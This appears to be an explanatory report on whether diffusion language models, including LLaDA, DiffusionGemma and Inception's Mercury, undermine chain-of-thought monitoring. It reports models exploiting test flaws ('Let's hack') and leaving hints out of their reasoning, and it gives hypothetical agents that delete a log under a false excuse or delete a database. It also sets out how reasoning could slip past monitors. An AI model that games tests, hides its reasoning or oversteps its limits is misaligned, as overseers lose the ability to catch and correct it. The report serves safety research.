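# Diffusion decoding and chain-of-thought monitorability: does faster text generation put a safety check at risk?

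## How diffusion decoding differs from writing one token at a time, and what a monitor reads

Diffusion language models draft many words at once and then refine the draft over several rounds. Most language models in wide use instead write one word after another, in reading order. The difference matters for an AI safety practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. A modern model usually writes out some reasoning before it answers, and a second, automated system can read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers developed this practice on models that write in reading order. Diffusion models, which their makers sell mainly on speed, need not write in that order, so reasoning that appears before an answer may have been written after it.

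### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word may be split into several. Digits and punctuation marks have tokens too. The model is a large neural network, and one run of it from input to output is called a forward pass. Each pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position that needs filling. Decoding is the procedure that turns those probabilities into text.

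Autoregressive decoding fills one position per pass. The network processes the prompt, the decoder picks a token from the resulting probabilities, that token joins the text, and the next pass takes in the prompt and the new token together. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, write this as a product in which each token depends only on the tokens to its left:

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

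Here $x$ is a text of $L$ tokens and $x_i$ is its $i$-th token. A text of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand passes, one after the other. The model also can't change a token once it has written it. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, count this as a weakness, because an early error stays in the text and can spoil everything after it. But the model can then only repair a mistake by writing a correction later in the text, which helps anyone overseeing it, since a reader will find both the mistake and the correction.

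In an invented example, a model is asked how many coins Ana has if she starts with 5, spends 2 and then finds 4. It replies "3 left + 4 found = 7", which is seven tokens. Under autoregressive decoding, the first pass produces "3" from the question alone. The second produces "left" from the question and the "3", and so on, until the seventh produces "7" with "3 left + 4 found =" already in its input. The network may or may not have used the written 3 to produce the 7, but the written 7 cannot have influenced the 3, because the 3 was written first.

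### Many positions at once

Diffusion is familiar from image generators, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Text needs a different kind of noise because a token cannot be slightly blurred.

A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in blanks. The standard example is LLaDA, built by Nie and colleagues. In training, they took a real text, drew a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and blanked out each token with probability $t$. The network learned to predict the missing tokens from the remaining ones on both sides of each gap. To generate text, the model starts from a canvas, a fixed-length block of token positions that are all blank.

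A denoising step is one pass over the whole canvas that gives every blank a candidate token and a probability, which serves as a measure of confidence. The decoder keeps some candidates and returns the others to blank. In LLaDA, a schedule sets the proportion: when the noise level falls from $t$ to $s$, a fraction $s/t$ of the candidates goes back to blank on average. With four equal steps, the first takes the level from 1 to 0.75, so about three quarters go back. In theory, the decoder should choose at random which candidates to keep, but Nie and colleagues found it effective to keep the most confident, and Kuleshov and colleagues report that every open-source diffusion model now uses some form of confidence rule. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) say that a token commits at the step after which it never returns to blank.

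The table uses the example of Ana's coins to show what can happen to a canvas of seven positions over four denoising steps. The confidences in brackets are made up. Following the schedule above, the decoder keeps two candidates in each of the first three steps and the last one in the fourth.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, candidates | 5 (0.41) | coins (0.38) | + (0.62) | 4 (0.71) | coins (0.35) | = (0.95) | 7 (0.88) |
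| Canvas afterwards | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | = | 7 |
| Step 2, candidates | 5 (0.46) | left (0.52) | + (0.90) | 4 (0.93) | found (0.57) | | |
| Canvas afterwards | □ | □ | + | 4 | □ | = | 7 |
| Step 3, candidates | 3 (0.72) | left (0.81) | | | found (0.86) | | |
| Canvas afterwards | □ | left | + | 4 | found | = | 7 |
| Step 4, candidates | 3 (0.98) | | | | | | |
| Canvas afterwards | 3 | left | + | 4 | found | = | 7 |

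The finished sentence is identical to the autoregressive one, token for token. Its history is close to the reverse:

| Token | 3 | left | + | 4 | found | = | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive pass that writes it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Diffusion step at which it commits | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The answer commits in step 1, and the 3 that the sum appears to depend on commits last. By then the network's input includes "left + 4 found = 7", so it could get 3 by subtracting 2 from 5, as the question requires, or by working backwards from the answer and subtracting 4 from 7. The printed text would be the same either way. Yeom and colleagues call a response answer-first when its answer commits before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it. This response qualifies because the first five tokens have a median commitment step of 3.

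Suppose step 1 had put a 9 in the last position, as if Ana had spent nothing. Plain masked diffusion cannot change the 9 later, and the easiest way to complete the canvas around it is "5 left + 4 found = 9", which is correct arithmetic but supports a wrong answer.

Yeom and colleagues caution, however, that a log of commitments records when tokens became fixed on the canvas, not the order of computation inside the network. The 7 in step 1 may come from a sound calculation within a single pass. An autoregressive network may also have determined its answer internally before it writes any reasoning, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning. They have to infer this, for instance by reading the network's internal activity or by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. With a diffusion model, anyone who keeps the intermediate canvases can see part of the evidence directly.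 Nie and colleagues did something similar when they printed a worked sum with each token shaded by how late the model had predicted it, which the finished text alone does not show.

### Revision, and long texts in blocks

The other common kind of text noise is random tokens. In this method, called uniform-state diffusion, the canvas starts out full of random tokens from the vocabulary, and denoising replaces them until the result looks like real text. Google's DiffusionGemma uses it. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes the difference that matters for Ana's 9. Masked diffusion locks in a word once it replaces a blank, whereas uniform-state diffusion replaces a token with fresh noise if its probability drops as its surroundings change, so the position is open again. *The Diffusion Duality* (2025) also describes a position in a masked model as either blank or final, while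 a position in a uniform-state model can change many times.

So a random-token model could write 9, fill in "3 left", and then replace the 9 with 7. This corrects the arithmetic, but the final text doesn't show the correction, which an autoregressive model would have had to write out.

In practice, the two families overlap. Some masked models add a procedure that blanks visible tokens so the network can predict them again, and others learn to overwrite them directly. Masking has advantages that keep it in use. *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026) credits the success of masked models partly to a simple training objective. Kuleshov and colleagues say that masked models tend to predict text better, while uniform-state models can generate it in fewer steps.

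A canvas has a fixed size, so current models generate long outputs block by block. The model fully denoises one canvas, adds the finished block to the prompt, and starts a new canvas. Kuleshov and colleagues give block sizes of 16 tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for LLaDA (which can also fill a whole response as one canvas) and 256 for DiffusionGemma. Working in blocks limits how far the writing order can differ from the reading order. A 2,000-token chain of reasoning takes eight canvases of 256 tokens. The model can write the tokens within each canvas in any order, but nothing in the eighth canvas can influence the first, and an answer in the eighth is written after the other seven are finished. Answer-first writing is therefore mostly a risk where the reasoning and the answer share a canvas.

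The reason to use diffusion decoding is speed. When an autoregressive model serves one person, it spends most of its time moving the network's weights from memory to the processor, which sits partly idle. According to Google, processing 256 positions in one pass for a single user makes use of that idle capacity. Generation time then depends more on the number of denoising steps than on the length of the text. However, the model chooses each token in a step without taking into account the others chosen in that step, so they can clash. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been fine.

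Some models pass more than tokens from step to step. A blank doesn't record the candidates the decoder just discarded, so the work of computing them is wasted. DiffusionGemma therefore also passes on a self-conditioning vector for each position, a list of numbers that encodes the current token probabilities there. In Ana's case, the vector at position 1 could carry forward "probably 5, possibly 3" while a reader of the canvas saw only a blank. LLaDA passes on only the canvas.

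### What a monitor reads

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. It began as a prompting technique, when people found that models did better on hard questions if asked to think aloud. Developers now train reasoning models to reason at length before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this made the text more useful for oversight. Training constantly pushes ordinary model output to look helpful and harmless, but a reasoning model's reward typically depends on the final result, and the reasoning only has to contribute to it. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training has removed from the answer, including an intention to misbehave. For example, models caught exploiting a flaw in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

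A CoT monitor is an automated system that reads this text, usually with other information about the task, and flags what looks suspicious. The surrounding system can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), monitors are now commonly language models themselves and may read an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. In tests described in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

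Faithfulness and monitorability are easily confused. Faithfulness is how far the reasoning text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict specified properties of the model's behaviour, such as whether an action will cause harm, from what it is allowed to read. Reasoning text is often unfaithful. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2025, which the Brazilian magazine Exame recounts in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

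Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show how reasoning can be faithful but still hard to monitor. They asked models to find security flaws in code. Then they suppressed a direction in one model's internal activity that corresponded to the point in its written reasoning where it identified a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest evidence that the written step was connected to the verdict. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and even the reference solution, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common grade would have scored 53%. The jury tended to accept plausible stories, a problem that more faithful reasoning would not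 have fixed.

The same researchers also report an opposite case. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 examples by whether a false appeal to expert authority had swayed a model's answer, but seven attempts to locate the mechanism inside the network failed, and the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified. The perfect score is somewhat suspect because a rule that used only the final answers would have matched it. Even so, the case is a reason not to treat a good monitoring score as proof that the reasoning is genuine.

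This distinction matters a good deal for diffusion models. Suppose an agent's canvas settles on an action, such as deleting a log file, before the reasoning that appears above it. That reasoning may not be an accurate record of how the agent reached the decision. The monitor still has the information it needs if the reasoning includes the fact that the log would expose an earlier error, but not if the only reason given is an excuse about saving disk space. Filling in the reasoning after the action makes such excuses possible but not inevitable, so researchers need to measure how often they occur.

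Korbak and colleagues argue for monitoring partly on the grounds that hard tasks force a model to write out its working, a premise that diffusion decoding also challenges. An autoregressive model gets more computation for a hard problem mainly by writing more. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a diffusion model can also get it by running more denoising steps over the same text, which adds nothing for a monitor to read. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) observe that later tokens in a canvas can shape earlier ones and that the model passes vectors as well as text between steps. Neither is visible in the final text. A developer could also give the monitor the intermediate canvases, but they are far bulkier than the finished text, and the vectors would still need translating. It remains an open question how much a monitor loses when the model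 doesn't write in reading order and some of its intermediate states are not text.

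## The July 2025 call to weigh monitorability when choosing an architecture

Google announced Gemini Diffusion, a text diffusion model, on 20 May 2025 in a post that was mostly about speed (Google, *Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model*, 2025). A day later, in *Which AI Safety techniques will be ineffective against diffusion models?*, Thomas (2025) asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, whether chain-of-thought monitoring could extend to such models or whether their intermediate states would be too incoherent to monitor. The one person who replied said they lacked deep technical knowledge and guessed that monitoring would transfer badly.

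A commenter on another post, *Gemini Diffusion*, relayed AI safety researcher Peter Barnett's remark that there was no clear way to get a faithful chain of thought from a diffusion model. Other commenters thought the difference was smaller than it looked. One pointed out that a diffusion model has to produce a long text piece by piece, in order, much as an ordinary language model does. Nobody in either discussion had tested monitoring.

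Eight weeks after the announcement, on 15 July, Korbak and colleagues published a much fuller argument for protecting chain-of-thought monitoring and asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture. The 41 authors included Yoshua Bengio, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute, and researchers from independent groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Four other people endorsed the paper: Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman. A footnote attributes the views to the individual authors and not necessarily to their institutions, so the paper does not commit any company to its recommendations. A revision in December 2025 left the argument and recommendations unchanged.

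### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be monitorable. The first is necessity, since some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing out its reasoning. The second is propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

The necessity argument rests on the structure of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer uses the output of the layer below, including its output for earlier tokens. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward through the text. It can return from the top to the bottom only through the written output, when the top layer produces a token and the bottom layer takes it as input at the start of the next pass.

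Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer can carry out one step of a calculation and that a model has 60 layers. The model can then do up to 60 steps in a row, each using the result of the one before, without writing anything. A problem with 200 such steps takes at least four passes through the layers, so the model has to write out intermediate results as tokens at least three times. A wider network could do more work in parallel, but it couldn't do more steps in a row.

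Korbak and colleagues combine two claims in what they call the externalized reasoning property. On sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from how information moves through the network. The second depends on training, because models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing and mostly keep using words as people do. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the network stops a model from giving its tokens private meanings.

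The property helps a monitor only if the dangerous behaviour requires difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst behaviours probably do, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, because they require planning and avoiding detection. They are less sure about other harms, especially as people give AI systems more high-stakes work in which a single bad action needs little thought. A model could also write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally.

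The evidence for propensity is only observational, but there is a fair amount of it. Besides the models that wrote "Let's hack", others have stated what they were doing in phrases such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. He also thought that researchers overstate how unfaithful reasoning is, because they tend to test it on tasks where the model doesn't need to reason in writing. But a model's habit of revealing its reasoning can change, for example if it learns that someone is reading or if a developer penalises long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's good record so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

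### Four threats, none of them diffusion

Korbak and colleagues list four ways in which monitorability could decline, and three of them concern training:

- **More reinforcement learning.** This kind of training rewards a model for correct final results, which gives it no particular reason to keep its reasoning legible. In earlier experiments, models trained on outcomes drifted away from ordinary English.
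- **Direct supervision of the reasoning.** A developer might train the chain of thought to be shorter, or to contain nothing offensive, and so make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches decisions.
- **Indirect pressure.** Largely the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers can change its reasoning too.

The remaining threat is novel architectures, which could remove the need to write out reasoning however carefully the developer trains the model. Korbak called this threat "probably most worrying" in his talk. The paper cites two lines of research. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the network's final internal state straight back into its first layer in place of a token, which opens a route from the top of the stack to the bottom that an ordinary Transformer lacks. Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, repeat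 some or all of their layers several times before each token, which in effect makes the stack taller. Models of either kind might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

Korbak and colleagues do not discuss text diffusion anywhere in the paper, although Gemini Diffusion was already public, so the paper isn't evidence that diffusion models are hard to monitor. Nor does the externalized reasoning property show that LLaDA and DiffusionGemma can be monitored just because they are Transformers, since Korbak and colleagues trace the flow of information specifically for autoregressive decoding. For this reason, Engels and colleagues use the word "architecture" for everything a model computes when it runs, including the repeated denoising steps. In the narrower sense, DiffusionGemma has the same architecture as the autoregressive Gemma 4.

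Applied to diffusion, the argument becomes a test of what can pass from the top of the stack back to the bottom between denoising steps, which differs between models. LLaDA can carry an intermediate result forward only in committed tokens, so the result stays somewhere in the finished text. DiffusionGemma can carry it in a token that it later replaces, or in its self-conditioning vectors. It could therefore work through the 200-step problem over four denoising steps on one canvas and leave none of the intermediate results in the final text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* formalizes this test and also separates LLaDA from DiffusionGemma.

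In DiffusionGemma, the original argument still applies from one canvas to the next. The self-conditioning vectors start empty on each new canvas, so anything the model carries over from earlier canvases has to be in the finished text. The propensity argument may also apply, since diffusion models learn from human writing too, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

Experiments on looped models suggest that an architecture diagram is a poor guide to how monitorable a model's reasoning will be. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested small open models called Ouro, which can run with different numbers of loops. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In stress tests, they told the models to hide what had influenced their answers, and a monitor judged whether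 the reasoning still revealed it. When they doubled the loops from the default four to eight, the smaller model's monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score fell less on engineering questions and stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks.

The models solved most tasks about as well with eight loops as with four, so the extra loops had not simply made them less capable overall. But Wang and colleagues found no sign that looped models were systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. That comparison is noisy because the models also differed in their training, and the largest falls in monitorability occurred in a model with only 1.4 billion parameters. Still, looping, one of the July 2025 paper's examples of a worrying architecture, reduced monitorability in some conditions and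 not in others.

### What the paper recommends

Korbak and colleagues make three recommendations to the developers of the most advanced models. Two involve system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to describe their abilities and safety tests.

1. **"Develop effective evaluations of CoT monitorability."** Developers and other researchers should agree on standard tests that reveal when a chain of thought is monitorable enough.
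2. **"Publish evaluation results in system cards when such evaluations exist."** Developers should run the tests periodically and report their methods and limitations along with the results. They may stop if the tests demonstrably lack safety value for their purposes.
3. **"Use monitorability scores in training and deployment decisions."** Developers should consider the scores alongside other measures of capability and safety, as part of an overall assessment of risk.

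The third recommendation includes an example about architecture. Developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and then document their decision in the system card if they deploy the model. The wording is mild, the explanation comes after the decision, and it is unclear whether a developer would have to give one for a model used only internally. The example also assumes that the chain of thought is already known to be unmonitorable. A company that replaced its reasoning model with a diffusion model would have to test this first, and it would find no guidance on what to do if monitorability were only partly lost.

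Korbak and colleagues also say that nobody knows what level of monitorability is enough for safety in a given setting, and that a monitor's accuracy wouldn't be enough to determine this. A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the developer can easily ask the model to try again, and one that does well in ordinary tests may fail against a model that is trying to evade it.

The other two examples concern changes during training. If monitorability declines during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The closest equivalent for diffusion would be to keep using the autoregressive model. A developer might also accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what people want. Korbak and colleagues leave room for such trades because they think some ways of training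 a model's reasoning might make it substantially safer, and a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could rule these out. The benefit in their example is safety, and the paper contains no example of giving up monitorability for speed, though it doesn't forbid it.

Korbak and colleagues also recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety research and warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe. They take no position on whether companies should show users the full chain of thought. Users who see it could report problems, but companies might feel pressure to train models to produce presentable reasoning.

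### Would competition override it?

Bowen Baker, a co-author at OpenAI, presented the paper mainly as a way to attract attention and research. He told TechCrunch that chain-of-thought reasoning "could go away in a few years if people don't really concentrate on it", as quoted in Futurism's *Black Boxed In*. When Korbak and colleagues posted the paper on LessWrong, another co-author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was glad that everyone now knew that everyone else knew about the danger. He added that this "doesn't commit anyone to anything, but it's a start".

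In the same discussion, the researcher Jacob Hilton doubted that any firm rule would last. He recalled that safety researchers had once preferred rewarding models for good reasoning steps to rewarding them for results, but that developers had rewarded results anyway because it worked better. He expected similar pressure on any safety rule that made it harder to build more capable models. But Hilton thought the paper had avoided this problem by asking developers to consider the harm to safety instead of setting a firm rule that they would soon break. Rohin Shah, a co-author at Google DeepMind, disputed this history, saying that few people had ever treated rewarding results as off limits, but he roughly agreed with Hilton's conclusions.

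Another commenter, Brendan Long, disputed the premise that reasoning text is not under pressure to look helpful. He reported that Claude could be led to reason its way to a wrong answer if the user asked nicely, which would be odd if its reasoning had been trained only to get answers right. Shah replied that he cared much more about the necessity argument, and would think monitoring worth studying even if developers trained the reasoning directly to look harmless. This defence is awkward for diffusion models because their decoding method calls the necessity argument into question.

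A later LessWrong post, *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, covers the competitive pressure in more detail. One commenter predicted that every AI company would adopt neuralese, a nickname for reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, if it made models meaningfully better. On the other side, the post lists the business value of being able to read a model's reasoning and the fact that nobody had made neuralese work at scale despite considerable effort. The second point is less reassuring for diffusion models, which already work well enough for companies to release them. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, also warns that commercial forces could end this visibility into AI reasoning.

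Events since then have borne out part of the worry. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. All three companies had published some evidence on monitorability, but none had reported all five of the indicators that Davies and Bearman consider most useful. In September, OpenAI disclosed a substantial fall in monitorability in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. Still, OpenAI had done much of what the 2025 paper recommended by testing for monitorability and publishing an unflattering result, and the paper did not require it to hold the model back.

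## Mercury and Mercury 2: diffusion decoding sold on speed

Inception, a Californian company, sells diffusion language models and markets them mainly on speed. Researchers from Stanford, UCLA and Cornell founded the company, and its chief executive, Stefano Ermon, co-invented the diffusion methods behind modern image generators.

Inception's first product, Mercury Coder, appeared in February 2025, three months before Gemini Diffusion. According to The Decoder's *Inception Labs introduces its Mercury Series of diffusion-based LLMs*, it generated more than 1,000 tokens per second on standard Nvidia chips, a speed that had previously required specialised hardware. It wrote code about as well as small autoregressive models such as GPT-4o-mini, and some customers had already begun replacing autoregressive models with it. *Mercury*, a technical report by Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues (2025),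 followed in June. It describes a Transformer trained to predict several tokens in parallel, in two sizes called Mini and Small. One co-author, Volodymyr Kuleshov, also co-wrote *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, so that guide is not a disinterested source.

### A reasoning model built on diffusion

Inception released Mercury 2 on 24 February 2026 and presented it as the first diffusion model built for reasoning. According to the press release, the model starts with a rough sketch of the full output and improves many tokens in each pass. No token is fixed permanently, so, like DiffusionGemma, the model can correct an error without leaving a trace in the finished text. Neither the press release nor Ermon's launch post, *Introducing Mercury 2*, gives the canvas size or mentions whether anything besides tokens passes from one denoising step to the next.

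The speed and test results in the table are Inception's own. The rivals' prices come from The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*.

| Model, with reasoning on | Tokens per second | Seconds per response, end to end | Price per million tokens, input / output | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Tool use (Tau2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
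| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | 1.7 | $0.25 / $0.75 | 74 | 67 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89 | 23.4 | $1.00 / $5.00 | 67 | 62 | 55 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 71 | 22.8 | not listed | 80 | 69 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not listed | 14.4 | $0.50 / $3.00 | 90 | 91 | 80 |

Inception measured the 1,009 tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Mercury 2 roughly matches Claude Haiku 4.5 on quality but is well behind Gemini 3 Flash. The widest gap is on Tau2, which tests how well agents use tools to serve customers. This gap matters because agents are among the main uses Inception advertises.

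Outside measurements support the claim that Mercury 2 is unusually fast. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) reproduces data for 7 June 2026 from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, in which Mercury 2 ranked first of 87 models at 1,075 tokens per second. The second-fastest model reached 358.

Later figures are much lower, at 338 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2*, but they are not comparable with the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *Inception* calculates speed by dividing output tokens by the total request time, including the wait before the first token. The 1.7-second response time looks harder to reproduce. Artificial Analysis has recorded waits of 3.64 to 6.67 seconds before Mercury 2 begins its answer. These tests may well use more demanding prompts than Inception's, and the 3.64-second wait still compares well with the median of 9.20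 seconds for models at similar prices.

### Later versions, and how easy it is to switch

Inception has since released two larger models that run at about the same speed. Ermon's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports 1,107 tokens per second for the September 2026 version. Mercury 3 followed on 19 October. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it generates 1,068 tokens per second and is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. The paper lists a standard price of $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens. Mercury 3 can take in a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for Mercury 2. Hiner (2026) notes in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* that Inception has not disclosed Mercury 3's total size.

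Several large suppliers offer these models. Mercury 2 is generally available on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to Microsoft's *Mercury-2*. Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, offers all three recent versions, and Mercury 3 is also on OpenRouter and Vercel. Amazon Web Services has offered the original Mercury and Mercury Coder since August 2025, according to its *Mercury foundation models from Inception Labs are now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025).

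The models also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so Inception can promise customers that they won't have to rewrite their software. Korbak and colleagues pictured a developer considering monitorability before adopting a new architecture. But a customer can switch to these models by editing little more than a model name and a web address, and nothing in that process prompts anyone to ask whether a monitor still works.

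### Why delay adds up in agent loops

Inception aims Mercury at coding assistants, voice services, search and agents. When a model responds slowly, callers hear a pause and programmers lose their train of thought. Delays are a bigger problem for agents because they call a model repeatedly, and each call usually depends on the previous result. Ermon writes that a single task can involve dozens of calls.

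Suppose an agent makes 40 calls in a row and generates 500 tokens in each, or 20,000 in total. At the speeds in Inception's press release, the generation time would be:

- Mercury 2: 20,000 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 20 seconds
- Claude Haiku 4.5: 20,000 ÷ 89 ≈ 225 seconds
- GPT-5 Mini: 20,000 ÷ 71 ≈ 282 seconds

The output would cost about 1.5 cents with Mercury 2 and 10 cents with Claude Haiku 4.5. A customer could also use the saved time to run more steps, which is how Ermon expects faster models to produce better results.

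By the same arithmetic, monitoring slows a faster agent by a larger proportion. If a monitor takes two seconds to check each action before the agent takes it, 40 checks add 80 seconds. The Claude Haiku 4.5 agent then takes about a third longer, at 305 seconds. The Mercury 2 agent takes five times as long, at 100 seconds, and loses most of the speed advantage that the customer paid for. Someone in a hurry could run the monitor afterwards instead, but it could then only report a harmful action, not block it.

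Real savings depend on how much of a job is generating text. The coding company Augment Code uses Mercury to condense the history of long sessions so that its agents can keep working. According to Ermon, Mercury cut the time for each condensation from roughly 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90%.

### What a monitor could read

Customers cannot monitor Mercury 2's chain of thought because they do not receive it. Inception's *Create a chat completion*, the technical reference for developers, lists every field a response can contain. There are fields for the answer, calls to outside tools and the number of reasoning tokens, but none for the reasoning itself. Baseten's *Mercury 2* shows a sample response that also includes a reasoning token count but no reasoning text. A later version of Inception's reference, which covers newer models, still distinguishes "visible output tokens" from reasoning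 tokens.

Customers can request a summary of the reasoning, but the option is off by default, and the summary may come back marked "unavailable" or "skipped". Unless the customer also tells the system to wait, the response can finish before the summary is ready. The summary would then arrive too late for a monitor that has to approve an action before it happens. LiteLLM's *Inception*, a guide to using Mercury through another company's software, demonstrates the summary option on a short arithmetic puzzle.

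A summary is a poor substitute for the reasoning in any case. Even an accurate summary could omit the one incriminating detail and leave the monitor nothing to flag. Inception's reference does not explain how the company produces the summaries or how much they leave out.

Mercury can show customers its intermediate drafts, a feature that autoregressive models have no equivalent of. Inception's *Streaming & Diffusion* describes a setting called "diffusing" that sends the full text as it stands at each denoising step. A monitor could use these drafts to spot a word that the model wrote and then replaced. But Inception offers the setting as a visual effect and describes the drafts as text on its way to becoming the final answer, without specifying whether they include the hidden reasoning. If they don't, a monitor would see how the answer changed but not whether the model settled on it before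 writing the reasoning.

According to the same guide, Mercury can send its response in blocks of refined text while it is still decoding. This suggests that it writes long outputs roughly in order, as other large diffusion models do, which would limit its ability to write an answer before the reasoning. But the press release describes the model as sketching its full output at the start. Without the block size or a log of when each token became fixed, outsiders can't tell how much of Mercury's reasoning could have come after its answer.

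Mercury may also produce little reasoning to read in some of the settings where its speed matters most. Inception's *Reasoning Efforts* lists four levels and describes the lowest, "instant", as best for voice, real-time conversation and high-volume automation. The default is "medium".

Most of these limits come from how Inception sells the model, not from diffusion decoding. An autoregressive model behind the same interface would be just as hard for a customer to monitor. Inception could presumably monitor the full reasoning on its own servers, though its launch posts for Mercury 2, 2.5 and 3 don't mention doing so. Mercury 2's weights are not public, so independent researchers cannot examine its internal activity as they can with LLaDA or DiffusionGemma.

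A web search found no system card or safety evaluation for any Mercury model. The Mercury 3 launch post covers quality, speed, price and customers' experiences, but gives no safety or monitorability results. Korbak and colleagues asked the developers of the most advanced models to publish monitorability scores, and Inception is not yet one of those developers.

### How far Mercury trails the strongest models

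Artificial Analysis combines the results of many tests into an Intelligence Index. In mid-2026, Mercury 2 scored 32.8 (Design for Online, *Inception*), while the leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 61.4 (MEO Advisors, *AA Intelligence Index*, 2026). On what appears to be a later and harder version of the index, Mercury 2 scores 11 and Mercury 2.5 scores 12 (Artificial Analysis, *Inception*). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). These later scores may not come from exactly the same version, but the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the Mercury models is too large for that to explain. The one-point gain is also hard to reconcile with Inception's claim that Mercury 2.5 was 40% more intelligent than Mercury 2.

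Mercury 3 may have narrowed the gap. Inception reports that it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheaper, faster models, not their best. TinyFish AI, a customer, found that it completed half of 50 web navigation tasks, significantly more than OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. The test was small, and Inception chose to publicise it. When *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) covered the launch, no outside group had published a test of the model, and Artificial Analysis still listed only the two earlier models in late October. Hiner thinks that diffusion models could match the best autoregressive ones within a year, but the independent scores so far give little support for this.

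The gap probably limits the danger from Mercury itself for now, since a model this far behind is less likely to manage the planning that serious sabotage requires. But Inception already uses groups of Mercury 3 agents to improve the model, and Hiner reports that they increased its speed by 16%. Mercury can also affect what stronger models do. When it summarizes an agent's history, as it does for Augment Code, the agent relies on that summary from then on. If Mercury left out a user's instruction not to touch a database, a more capable agent could delete the database with nothing suspicious in its own chain of thought. A monitor would have to compare the summary with the original session to find the cause.

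## Gemini Diffusion and DiffusionGemma: from demonstration to open release

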